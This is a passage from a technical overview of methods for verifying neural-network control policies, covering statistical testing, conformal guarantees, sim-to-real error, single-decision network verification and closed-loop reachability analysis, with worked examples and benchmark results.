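where fail(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a run fails when an upward gust exceeds six standard deviations, and that gust strength follows a bell curve centred on zero. The failure rate is about 10⁻⁹, and ordinary sampling would need some 10¹¹ runs to estimate it with a standard error of 10%. If the tester centres the sampling curve on six standard deviations, half the runs fail, each with a tiny weight, and about 700 runs give the same accuracy.

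This saving depends on knowing where the failures are. If the controller also fails in downward gusts of more than five standard deviations, the true failure rate is about 290 times higher. The shifted samples would almost never include such a gust, so the estimate would stay at 10⁻⁹ with the same small standard error. Falsification or adaptive stress testing can suggest where to sample, but the estimate will still leave out any failures they miss.

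The tester must also know the true density f far out in its tail, where data are scarcest. If real gusts vary 10% more than assumed, the failure rate is about 25 times higher. The weight of a run is the product of one ratio per step, and in long runs these products can vary so much that a handful of runs determines the whole estimate.

### Guarantees about the next trajectory

Conformal prediction uses a set of test runs to bound how badly the next run is likely to violate the specification. The tester scores each run by how severe its violation is. If all the runs, including the next one, are drawn independently from the same conditions, the next run's score is equally likely to take any rank among them. After 1,000 test runs, the chance that the next one scores worse than all of them is therefore at most 1 in 1,001.

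Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, applied this to a network that steers a simulated car past three obstacles. Their score adds up how far the car strays outside a known safe box at each step and how far it ends from the target. All 1,000 test runs scored zero. For 99.9% confidence, the method takes the score at rank 0.999 × 1,001, rounded up to 1,000, which is the worst score. Because this is zero, they conclude with 99.9% confidence that a future run will avoid the obstacles and reach the target.

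The clean-run formula gives a weaker result from the same data: 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. The two results are compatible because the conformal figure is an average over all the sets of 1,000 runs the tester could have drawn. A policy that fails in 0.3% of runs still produces a clean set about one time in 20. A tester who drew such a set and read 99.9% as the policy's success rate would underestimate its failure rate by a factor of three.

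All of these guarantees assume that operating conditions resemble test conditions. *When Environments Shift* (2026) defines distribution shift as a difference between the probability distributions of trajectories in the collected data and in deployment. One measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one event. If this distance is 0.01, a failure probability of 0.001 in testing could be as high as 0.011 in operation. A shift that hardly affects average performance can therefore make a claim about rare failures useless.

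Robust conformal prediction widens the guarantee to allow for a stated amount of distribution shift. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses it to predict failures while a system is running, and tests the method on a simulated robot arm. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies the idea to requirements that involve both space and time. The 2023 method needs an upper bound on the shift. The original test runs cannot provide this bound, so it has to come from operating data or a physical argument about how much conditions can change.

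Changing the policy also causes a distribution shift, because the plant then follows new trajectories. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) considers controllers that rely on a conformal bound on the error of a learned plant model. The model may be less accurate on the new trajectories, so the old bound no longer holds. The paper's method updates the controller in stages and limits how much the model error can grow at each stage. A simpler remedy is to run new tests on the final controller, as *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* does.

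### Weighting by the conditions of use

A policy's failure rate depends on its operational profile, the probability distribution of the tasks and starting conditions it will meet. In *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022) explicitly included this profile in the calculation. They tested this on an underwater robot that learned to dock in a cage.

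They divide the possible starting states into small regions. For each region, a reachability tool computes a set that contains every state the robot could enter, allowing for sensor error. A region counts as safe if this set never touches the cage. The failure probability is then

Σ G(Cᵢ) · (1 − sᵢ)

where G(Cᵢ) is the probability that a mission starts in region i, and sᵢ is 1 if the region is safe and 0 otherwise. Suppose that three regions account for 70%, 25% and 5% of missions, and the tool finds only the first two safe. The failure probability is then at most 5%. If stronger currents made 20% of missions start in the third region, the bound would rise to 20% with no change to the policy.

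Dong and colleagues sampled 500 starting states and found a higher failure probability than random simulation did. This is expected, because their method counts a region as unsafe whenever the tool cannot rule out a collision. With the original tool, errors built up so quickly that nearly every region looked unsafe. Their modified version gave tighter sets and cut the average computing time from 129 seconds to 7.

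The result remains statistical because they sampled the starting regions instead of covering them all. They took the profile from runs in a water tank and checked that it stabilised as they added samples. This check shows that they had enough tank data, but not that the tank resembles the sea. The method also requires a complete model of the robot and its surroundings.

### Building the test into training

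With all of these methods, the developer must repair the policy separately if it fails. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) combines training and testing in one loop. It trains the policy with an evolution strategy instead of the reinforcement learning algorithms described so far. This strategy makes random changes to all the network's weights at once, runs whole episodes, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored best.

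Training begins with a small set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. Once the policy is safe in all of them, the algorithm sets the policy's performance claim to its lowest return minus a small tolerance. It then tests the policy on new random scenarios. If the policy is unsafe or falls short of its claim in any of them, the algorithm adds those scenarios to the training set and resumes training. Otherwise, it outputs the policy with a certificate that, with 99% confidence, the policy is unsafe or falls short of its claim in at most 1% of scenarios.

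The clean-run formula requires 459 runs for this certificate, but Curcio and colleagues report well over 1,000 consecutive clean runs. The extra runs are valuable because the policy is tested again after each repair, and each time it may pass by luck while still imperfect. A policy that fails 1% of the time passes 459 runs about once in 100 attempts, and 1,000 runs about once in 23,000.

On a simulated humanoid, the certified minimum return was 12,240, higher than the best average return among the ten deep reinforcement learning algorithms compared (11,888). On a four-legged robot, it was 6,505, below the best average of 10,133. With 1% noise in sensors and actuators, the certified minimum fell by 10% for the humanoid and by 27% for a two-legged walker. The certificate allows the humanoid to fall in up to 1% of scenarios, although Curcio and colleagues state that it never falls.

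Six of 25 ready-made policies from a public collection passed the safety part of the test, including four of the 22 trained by deep reinforcement learning. A single unsafe run was enough to fail, so this does not show how often the other 19 were unsafe. In the follow-up work, *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, four versions of SAC were unsafe in 3% to 14% of pole-balancing scenarios and 5% to 48% of quadrotor scenarios. These scenarios started in a region where a linear controller is provably safe under a simplified model.

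The certificates require a lot of computation. Training the humanoid took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, or about 10,900 hours on one, while the deep reinforcement learning baselines took 5 to 20 hours on a single graphics processor. Lowering the limit on the failure rate from 1% to one in a million scenarios would require about 4.6 million runs without a failure, and a new set of runs after every repair.

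### Errors in the simulator

A certificate from simulation applies to the simulated plant, and the real plant may behave differently. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, tested two types of certified policy on a real quadrotor. One used a network alone, and the other added a network's correction to a linear controller. Both had passed the 1% test in simulation. On the real aircraft, the network-only policy completed its course, but the combined policy crashed at both control frequencies tested, 50 and 100 Hz.

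This did not happen in a more detailed simulator supplied by the aircraft's manufacturer, where the combined policy had performed better than the network alone. Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes to the linear controller, which was designed from an approximate model and performed poorly on the real aircraft.

The results of Cao and colleagues also weaken the case for measuring a policy's readiness for deployment by the size of its certified region, the set of starting states for which it has a certificate. The follow-up to SMC-ES, which gradually enlarges this region, proposes the measure based on tests of quadrotor policies in the manufacturer's simulator. Policies certified only for the initial region failed to complete a course, whereas those certified for the final, larger region succeeded. But in the tests by Cao and colleagues, the type of policy that crashed had the larger certified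 regions on average.

Engineers can measure a simulator's error by starting it and the machine in the same state, applying the same action and comparing the results. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) measures this error for a walking robot and finds that it differs between environments. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) adds the measured error to the simulator as uncertainty and tests the controller on the resulting model. All of its hardware demonstrations, on small wheeled robots and a quadruped, succeeded. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) lets the bound on the error vary with the state and action, but it compares a simple model with a high-fidelity simulator, so the bound doesn't cover the difference between that simulator and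 reality.

How a one-step error affects a whole run depends on the control loop. Suppose the simulator uses x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), and the real plant differs from it by at most γ at each step. With u = −0.7x, each step halves the gap between the real and simulated states and adds at most γ, so the gap never exceeds 2γ. If γ is 0.05 and the safe limit is 1, a tester can allow for the error by counting every simulated run that goes beyond 0.9 as a failure. In a chaotic loop, such as those Young and Pugeault found in walking tasks, the gap grows, so this margin does not work for long runs.

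The bound on the simulator's error is an estimate from a limited number of hardware runs. If simulated runs break the tightened limit with probability p₁, and the real machine exceeds the error bound with probability p₂, the real failure rate can be as high as p₁ + p₂. If 100 hardware runs all stay within the error bound, the clean-run formula gives 95% confidence only that p₂ is below about 3%. More simulation can lower the upper bound on p₁, but lowering the bound on p₂ to 0.1% at the same confidence would take 2,995 clean runs on the real machine.

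## Proofs about single decisions

Testing always leaves untested states between the tested ones. Neural network verification covers all of them, but only for one evaluation of the policy at a time. The engineer chooses a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, and a program tries to prove that no input in X leads to an output in Y.

The policy from the earlier example follows u = −0.7x except between 0.90 and 0.91, where it outputs 0. One possible specification requires the action to be at most −0.2 for every x from 0.5 to 1, which is enough to stop the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) from exceeding 1 at the next step. X is the interval from 0.5 to 1, and Y contains all actions above −0.2. A verification method is sound if it never declares an unsafe policy safe, so no sound method would pass this policy. A complete method always reaches a verdict given enough time, and here it would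 return a violating input such as 0.905.

If the policy chooses from a short list of actions, the network usually outputs a score for each one, and the specification compares scores. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. X contains every sensor reading within the noise limits, and Y contains every set of scores in which "forward" is highest. Linear inequalities describe both sets, so engineers can write them in VNN-LIB, a standard file format for verification tools.

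### Bounding the output

Many tools compute a set R that contains every output the network can produce from X, and possibly some that it cannot. There are three possible results:

- If R and Y do not overlap, no input in X is unsafe and the specification holds.
- If R lies entirely inside Y, every input in X is unsafe.
- If R lies partly inside Y, the check is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist only of outputs that the network never produces.

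Under the formal definition in the survey by Marzari and colleagues, a violation is reported only when R lies entirely inside Y. A policy with no reported violation may still be unsafe, because R may partly overlap Y.

A network with two ReLU units is enough to compare ways of computing R:

u = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x from −1 to 1

The engineer wants to prove that u is never negative. This is true because u rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from −1 to 0, then stays at 1.

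Interval bounds carry a lowest and a highest value through each layer. ReLU(x + 1) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x) between 0 and 1, so u lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range includes negative numbers, so the proof fails. The lower bound of −1 combines the lowest value of ReLU(x + 1), at x = −1, with the highest value of ReLU(x), at x = 1.

Splitting X at x = 0 solves the problem. On the left half, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(x + 1) lies between 0 and 1, so u lies in [0, 1]. On the right half, ReLU(x + 1) lies between 1 and 2 and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so u lies in [0, 2]. Neither range includes a negative number, which proves that the specification holds.

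Linear bounds succeed without a split because they keep track of how each unit depends on x. Throughout X, ReLU(x + 1) is simply x + 1. ReLU(x) is never below the line x, and never above the line (x + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends of X. Substituting these lines gives

(x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 ≤ u ≤ (x + 1) − x

The left side equals (x + 1)/2, which is at least 0 on X, and the right side equals 1. The result is [0, 1], the exact range.

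*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to whole networks with a method called CROWN. CROWN works backwards from the output to the input, replacing each unit with a line above or below it, depending on the sign of the weight that follows. This leaves two linear functions of the input, one above the network's output and one below it. A simple formula gives their extreme values over X.

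The lower line for a ReLU can have any slope from 0 to 1, and the choice affects the result. In the example, a slope of 0 gives an upper bound of 2 for u, a slope of ½ gives 1.5, and a slope of 1 gives the exact value. CROWN uses a slope of 1 if the unit's input range extends at least as far above zero as below it, and 0 otherwise.

CROWN also works for tanh, which many control policies use, with about 20% more computation than for ReLU. On image classifiers with more than 10,000 units, it computed bounds in about a minute on one processor core. A control policy with two layers of 64 units is far smaller, so speed is rarely a problem. The main weakness is that the bounds may be too loose to prove a true specification, so CROWN is sound but not complete.

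### Branch and bound

The linear bounds fail if X in the example extends from −2 to 1. Both units can then be either zero or positive, and the tool cannot prove a lower bound above −⅓ with any slope, even though the true minimum is still 0.

If the bounds over X are inconclusive, branch and bound divides X into two parts and computes new bounds for each. It discards every part it can prove safe, keeps dividing the others, and stops if it finds an input that violates the specification. In the example, one split at x = 0 is enough. On the left part, ReLU(x) is 0, so u = ReLU(x + 1), which cannot be negative. On the right part, both units are positive, so u = 1.

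The bounds improve because fewer units can switch between zero and positive within a smaller part. A tool can also split on a unit, treating its zero and positive cases separately. Splitting the inputs works well for policies that take only a few physical quantities as input, but the number of parts grows quickly with the number of inputs.

### Searching for an unsafe input

A solver can instead search directly for an unsafe input. It represents the network as a list of equations and inequalities, adds the condition that the output lies in Y, and looks for values that satisfy them all. Any solution includes an input that violates the specification, and if the solver can show that no solution exists, the specification holds.

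The ReLU units are the difficult part, because each one follows a different linear rule depending on the sign of its input z. A standard encoding gives each unit a switch b, which must be 0 or 1:

z = y − s, with 0 ≤ y ≤ M(1 − b) and 0 ≤ s ≤ Mb

Here y is the unit's output and M is larger than any possible |z|. When b = 0, s must be zero and y equals z. When b = 1, y must be zero. Once all the switches are set, only linear conditions remain, which are easy to solve. For the two-unit network on its original range, the solver checks two cases. If ReLU(x) is positive, u is 1. If it is zero, u = x + 1, which is negative only for x below −1, outside X, so neither case allows a negative u.

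With n units there are up to 2ⁿ cases. For a policy with two layers of 64 ReLU units, that is about 3 × 10³⁸, too many for any solver to check one by one. Solvers rule out most of the cases in groups, but no known method can do so efficiently for every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argues that finding a violation is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest of the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Checking a violation only requires running the network once.

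Their argument turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, already known to be NP-complete, into a question about a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "p or q or not r". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not r" is 1 − r, and a condition with three terms a, b and c becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

The result for each condition is 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these results. Its output can equal the number of conditions only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for verifying every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

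The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which the construction has to exclude. One way is to require ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to equal ε for a small ε, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired flaws in the original proof, including in its treatment of these intermediate values. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, but that it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit. These results concern the worst case, and a particular policy may be much easier to verify.

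### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

The Reluplex algorithm avoids most of the case splits by postponing them. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear inequalities, by giving each ReLU separate variables for its input and output. At first, these two values may not satisfy the ReLU function. Reluplex corrects the mismatches one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after correcting it five times. Katz and colleagues often observed that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs determined which case applied to each of the others.

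They tested it on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's designers had computed a score for each advisory in each situation and stored the scores in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Because certified aircraft computers have limited memory, the designers explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. The networks each have 300 ReLU units and five inputs, which describe the speeds and relative position of the aircraft and an intruder. Each network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

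These networks are a common benchmark for policy verification, but they were not trained by deep reinforcement learning. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, explain that the table the networks were trained to reproduce came from dynamic programming, which computes the best choice from a model of the aircraft's motion.

Katz and colleagues checked ten specifications, some on most of the networks and others on just one. The table gives the results for seven of them.

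| Situation and requirement | Networks proved | Violated | Timed out | Hours, without timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear" stays within a threshold | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| Similar situation: "clear" is never the worst advisory | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| Intruder directly ahead (two specifications): never advise "clear" | 42 for each | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: advise a strong right turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
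| Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": advise "clear" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |

Reluplex also proved the other three specifications, each on one network. In a separate comparison on eight simpler problems, it solved each one within 93 seconds. The best of the five general-purpose solvers solved three within the four-hour limit.

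A violation may mean that the specification is wrong. Katz and colleagues judged the 35 violations in the second row acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The violation in the last row was a real error, because the network disagreed with the original table. A policy trained by deep reinforcement learning usually has no such table to show whether a violation is a real error.

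Reluplex also uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers at every step, and the rounding errors can make a proof unsound. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

### Which tools scale to trained policies

Since then, researchers have built many other verification tools and compared them in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The tools ran on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to fix their settings before seeing the final tests.

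Marzari and colleagues classify verification methods for reinforcement learning policies by whether the guarantee is formal or probabilistic, whether it covers one decision or a sequence, and how strong it is. They also note whether a tool can handle a trained policy without major changes. All but one of the formal methods in their table cover only single decisions, and they describe this kind of verification as the most mature.

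Their benchmarks test whether sensor noise can change a policy's action. Many tools performed similarly on one of the ACAS Xu specifications, but the differences were much larger on policies for tasks such as pole balancing and lunar landing. Tools that propagate bounds scaled better than exact solvers as the number of checks increased. Two tools scaled particularly well: α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN's linear bounds with branch and bound, and ModelVerification.jl, which also uses linear bounds.

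A tool's speed on ACAS Xu therefore does not reliably predict its speed on trained policies. These benchmarks used fully connected ReLU networks with discrete actions, so the comparison does not show which tool would be fastest for a tanh policy that sets a torque. Marzari and colleagues still recommend solver-based search for debugging, because it returns a specific state where the policy fails.

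### Finding all the unsafe inputs

Enumeration methods try to find every input in X that leads to an output in Y, because one violating input does not show whether violations affect a tiny region or half of X. A developer can then collect more training data in the unsafe region or have another controller take over there. Exact enumeration is even harder than finding a single violation. It is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a problem like 3-SAT.

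*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on VCAS, a set of aircraft collision avoidance networks. The task was to find all inputs for which the first of nine outputs was highest, as a stand-in for an unsafe set. The table shows averages over the networks.

| Method | Share of the set found | Wrongly included | Regions | Time |
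|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | 100% | 0% | 131 | 6,352 s |
| PREMAP (proved bounds) | 90.8% | 0% | 15 | 12.8 s |
| RF-ProVe (sampling) | 90.5% | 0.06% | 15 | 0.3 s |

RF-ProVe runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains decision trees to separate the inputs in the set from the rest. Each tree divides X into boxes, and the method keeps the boxes in which every sample belongs to the set. If a box has too few samples, the method draws more, and it rejects the box if any of them falls outside the set. The number of samples required comes from the same formula as for clean simulation runs. For 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of a box belongs to the set, 1,379 samples are needed. This confidence applies to each box separately, so among thousands of candidate boxes, a few that fall short of 99.5% could still pass.

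Most of the time saved on VCAS came from accepting an incomplete answer. PREMAP, which makes no errors in the regions it returns, was about 500 times faster than exact enumeration, and sampling was about 40 times faster than PREMAP. Both missed more than 9% of the set. If the set contained unsafe inputs, the missing part would matter much more than the 0.06% wrongly included, because an operator who avoided only the listed regions would still be exposed to the missing ones. The percentages also measure volume, so a small missed region could contain states that the plant visits often.

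Sampling had a clearer advantage on a harder task, in which a policy flies a simulated aircraft into formation. PREMAP found 78.7% of the set, short of the 90% target, in 656 seconds with 1,002 boxes. RF-ProVe found 90.1% in 66 seconds with 136 boxes, though 0.3% of the boxes' volume was wrong. Exact enumeration could not handle networks of this size.

### Comparing two decisions

An engineer who does not know the right action in every state may still know how the action should change when the state changes. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) verify such requirements on three policies trained by deep reinforcement learning. They place two copies of the network side by side and give one the input x and the other x + s, where s is a small change. A robustness specification lets every input change slightly and limits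 the difference between the two actions. A monotonicity specification changes selected inputs in a given direction and forbids the action from moving too far in the wrong direction.

Katz and colleagues had tried the same two-copy idea for robustness, but this doubled the number of ReLU units, so Reluplex succeeded only on small networks. Zangooei and colleagues make the problem easier by dividing it into separate questions. One policy they check, Pensieve, chooses among six bitrates for streaming video. A small increase in measured network speed should not make it drop three or more levels. Only six pairs of choices would break this rule, such as the highest bitrate before the increase and the lowest after it. The tool uses a solver to check whether each pair is possible. If none is, the rule holds for every x in the chosen range.

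Smaller networks were easier to verify. Two versions of Pensieve, with 128 and 64 units per layer, earned almost the same reward, but the smaller one had about 45% fewer questions unanswered after the ten-minute limit. Using more than one solver also helped. For the larger version, about 60% of the answers came from only one of the two solvers, while the other timed out. Further training sometimes broke a specification that had held earlier, so a proof from partway through training does not guarantee that the final policy meets the specification.

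Some of the violations were large. A second policy, CMARS, divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users. In one lightly loaded state, changing its inputs by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the allocation from 3 units to 29. The network had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons, so even a small policy can be extremely sensitive to small input changes.

The third policy, Aurora, has a continuous action that adjusts the rate at which a computer sends data. With each input limited to 70% of its range, all three solvers proved that small changes to the inputs could not turn a clear increase in the rate into a clear decrease. Because Aurora has nine inputs, these proofs covered only 0.7⁹, or 4%, of the full input volume. Over the full ranges, one solver found violations of all three specifications, and the other two timed out. The proofs do not apply to the original policy,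 because Zangooei and colleagues verified a retrained version with ReLU units in place of tanh units.

A policy can satisfy these specifications without being useful. Zangooei and colleagues point out that a network that always outputs the same action is perfectly robust and never moves in the wrong direction.

### Why safe decisions are not enough

A proof about one decision does not account for how the plant reached its present state, so it can raise false alarms. Pensieve and Aurora both take a history of recent measurements as input, and a solver may return a counterexample whose history would never occur in practice. The problem is worse for policies with memory. Marzari and colleagues note that standard methods may include memory contents that no real sequence of observations could produce, and that distinguishing these from those that can occur is an open problem.

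More seriously, the proof also doesn't cover what happens after the action. Suppose an engineer requires that the action always oppose the deviation, stay between −1 and 1, and change by no more than the measurement does. The policy u = −0.1x meets all three requirements for every x from −1 to 1. But under this policy the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) becomes x(k+1) = 1.1x(k), so a deviation of 0.5 grows beyond 1 at the eighth step. To rule this out, the engineer has to include the plant's equations in the specification, which makes it a claim about the closed loop.

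Bak and Tran found the same problem in the ACAS Xu networks when they analysed them together with the motion of the aircraft. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, that the aircraft obeyed every advisory immediately and that the intruder flew straight at constant speed. Even so, within a minute of computing they usually found a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft were at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. In one case, the system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into danger.

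## Proofs about the whole control loop by reachability

Bak and Tran found their near-collisions by following the networks and the aircraft together through time. Reachability analysis does this for a whole set of starting states at once, so it can also prove that no collision occurs. If f is the plant's equation, π the policy and X₀ the set of starting states, the reachable sets are

R(0) = X₀, R(k+1) = all states f(x, π(x)) with x in R(k)

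For a nonlinear loop, computing these sets exactly is intractable, as Everett, Habibi and How (2021) note in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. Tools instead compute an over-approximation at each step, a set that contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones:

1. Start with the set X₀.
2. Bound the actions that the network can output from the current set, for example with CROWN.
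3. Use the plant's equation to compute a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Check this set against the specification, then return to step 2.

A reach-avoid specification requires the plant to enter a goal set by a stated time without touching an unsafe set. The tool proves it by showing that no computed set overlaps the unsafe set and that the set at the stated time lies entirely inside the goal. As in checks of a single decision, a partial overlap with the unsafe set is inconclusive. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes an alternative that adds the specification as extra layers after the plant's equations and tests whether a violation is feasible.

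A real plant also moves between control steps, so tools compute a set for each interval that covers every state the plant could reach during it. The sequence of these sets is called a flowpipe.

### How over-approximation grows

Take the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) with u = −0.7x, starting anywhere between −1 and 1. A tool that bounds the two terms separately finds that 1.2x lies between −1.2 and 1.2 and u between −0.7 and 0.7, so it places the next state between −1.9 and 1.9. This ignores that u is negative whenever x is positive.

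The bound grows 1.9-fold at every step, to 3.6, 6.9, 13.0 and 24.8 after five steps. The true bound after five steps is 0.031, almost 800 times smaller. With these bounds, a tool could not prove that the state stays between −2 and 2 for two steps, although the true deviation halves at every step.

Linear bounds on the network avoid most of this error. Suppose a network approximates the rule, and CROWN proves that its output is always within 0.05 of −0.7x. Substituting this into the plant's equation puts the next state within 0.05 of 0.5x. The bound on |x| then shrinks from 1 to 0.55 after one step, 0.325 after two and 0.128 after five. It continues to shrink towards 0.1 instead of growing.

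Better bounds cannot keep the reachable set small when the control loop itself moves nearby states further apart. In the chaotic walking tasks of Young and Pugeault, even the exact reachable set would spread out over time.

With several state variables, the shape of the computed set matters too. Suppose a plant rotates its two-dimensional state by 45 degrees per step, and a tool encloses the result in an upright box each time. If the set starts as an upright square, each step makes the box √2 times as wide. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

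### Zonotopes, Taylor models and splitting

A zonotope avoids the wrapping effect in a linear plant. It is the set of all points

x = c + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + … + gₘzₘ, with each z between −1 and 1

where c is the centre and each g is a fixed vector. A linear plant multiplies c and every g by the same matrix, so a rotated square stays a rotated square. The shared z variables also preserve the link between state and action. In the running example, x starts as z₁, the network's action is −0.7z₁ + 0.05z₂, and the next state is 0.5z₁ + 0.05z₂. The two z₁ terms partly cancel, as they do in the real loop. Each step adds new z variables, so tools eventually have to merge some of them and lose a little precision.

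Taylor models extend this idea to curved relationships. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that covers the remaining error. For a pendulum angle θ between −0.5 and 0.5 radians, for example,

sin θ = θ − θ³/6 ± 0.0003

If gravity contributes sin θ to the motion and the policy subtracts θ, enclosing each term in its own interval bounds the sum by ±0.98. The two θ terms cancel in the Taylor model, which tightens the bound to ±0.021, close to the true maximum.

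Taylor models can also enclose the solution of a differential equation between control steps, as Shen and Chou (2026) describe in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*. The tool starts with a rough polynomial for the trajectory and improves it by repeatedly integrating the plant's equation along it. It then proposes an interval for the remaining error and integrates once more. If the resulting error fits inside the proposed interval, the enclosure is valid. Otherwise, the tool tries a wider interval.

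Splitting the starting set, like splitting a network's inputs, helps even with crude bounds. In the running example, cutting the interval from −1 to 1 into 100 pieces lowers the five-step bound from 24.8 to 0.28. The number of pieces again grows quickly with the number of variables, but a tool can analyse many pieces in parallel.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

The annual ARCH-COMP competition has a category for control loops that contain neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same hardware. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can represent curved sets. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both use Taylor models for the plant, but CROWN-Reach bounds the network with CROWN, while JuliaReach uses zonotopes for it. The fourth tool, immrax, uses intervals and polytopes (sets with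 flat faces).

The table shows selected results. It leaves out immrax, which assumed that the network updates its action continuously instead of at fixed intervals. "Violation" means that the tool found a run that breaks the specification.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Small vehicle reaches a target | Proved, 8 s | Proved, 11 s | Proved, 7 s |
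| Double pendulum, wider limits | Undecided | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s |
| Double pendulum, tighter limits | Violation, 6 s | Violation, 1 s | Violation, 0.4 s |
| Airplane stays within limits | Violation, 7 s | Violation, 6 s | Violation, 2 s |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds a height | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Undecided |
| Spacecraft obeys a speed limit | Undecided | No result | Undecided |
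| Robot navigation, ordinary training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, trained over sets | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 8 s |

When these three tools reached verdicts on the same problem, the verdicts matched. Violations were usually quick to find because one bad run is enough to show that the specification fails. CORA first simulates random runs. If one breaks the specification, CORA recomputes that run with reachable sets, because an ordinary simulation contains numerical errors and cannot prove the violation by itself.

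The quadrotor has 12 state variables and a network with three hidden layers of 64 units. Each position and velocity coordinate starts anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and the quadrotor has to settle at a height between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds. CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour because it divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the specification only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide, which is a trillionth of the original volume because six coordinates are uncertain. JuliaReach's simulations suggested that the controller works from the full set, so the proof probably failed there because the bounds were too imprecise.

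No tool proved the specification for the spacecraft docking controller, which is one of the few in the competition trained by reinforcement learning. Its network has two hidden layers of 256 tanh units and steers a 12-kilogram spacecraft towards another one. For 40 seconds, the speed must satisfy

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

in metres and seconds. The starting position is between 70 and 106 metres away along each of two axes, and each velocity component is between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s.

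CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its reachable set grew too large to prove the specification. JuliaReach proved it after halving the range of starting velocities, which leaves a quarter of the original starting set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit, the only one of its kind in the competition. The starting set also leaves little room for error. At its nearest corner the limit is 0.403 m/s and the fastest starting speed is 0.396 m/s, so over-approximating the speed by 2% would cross the limit before the controller acts. Halving the velocities lowers the fastest starting speed to 0.198 m/s.

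Pole balancing on a cart was also hard, although the plant has only four state variables. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the specification covers ten seconds, so a tool must bound the network 500 times in a row. CORA was the only tool to prove the specification. It did so in 227 seconds, after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width, which left about 2.6% of the original volume of starting states.

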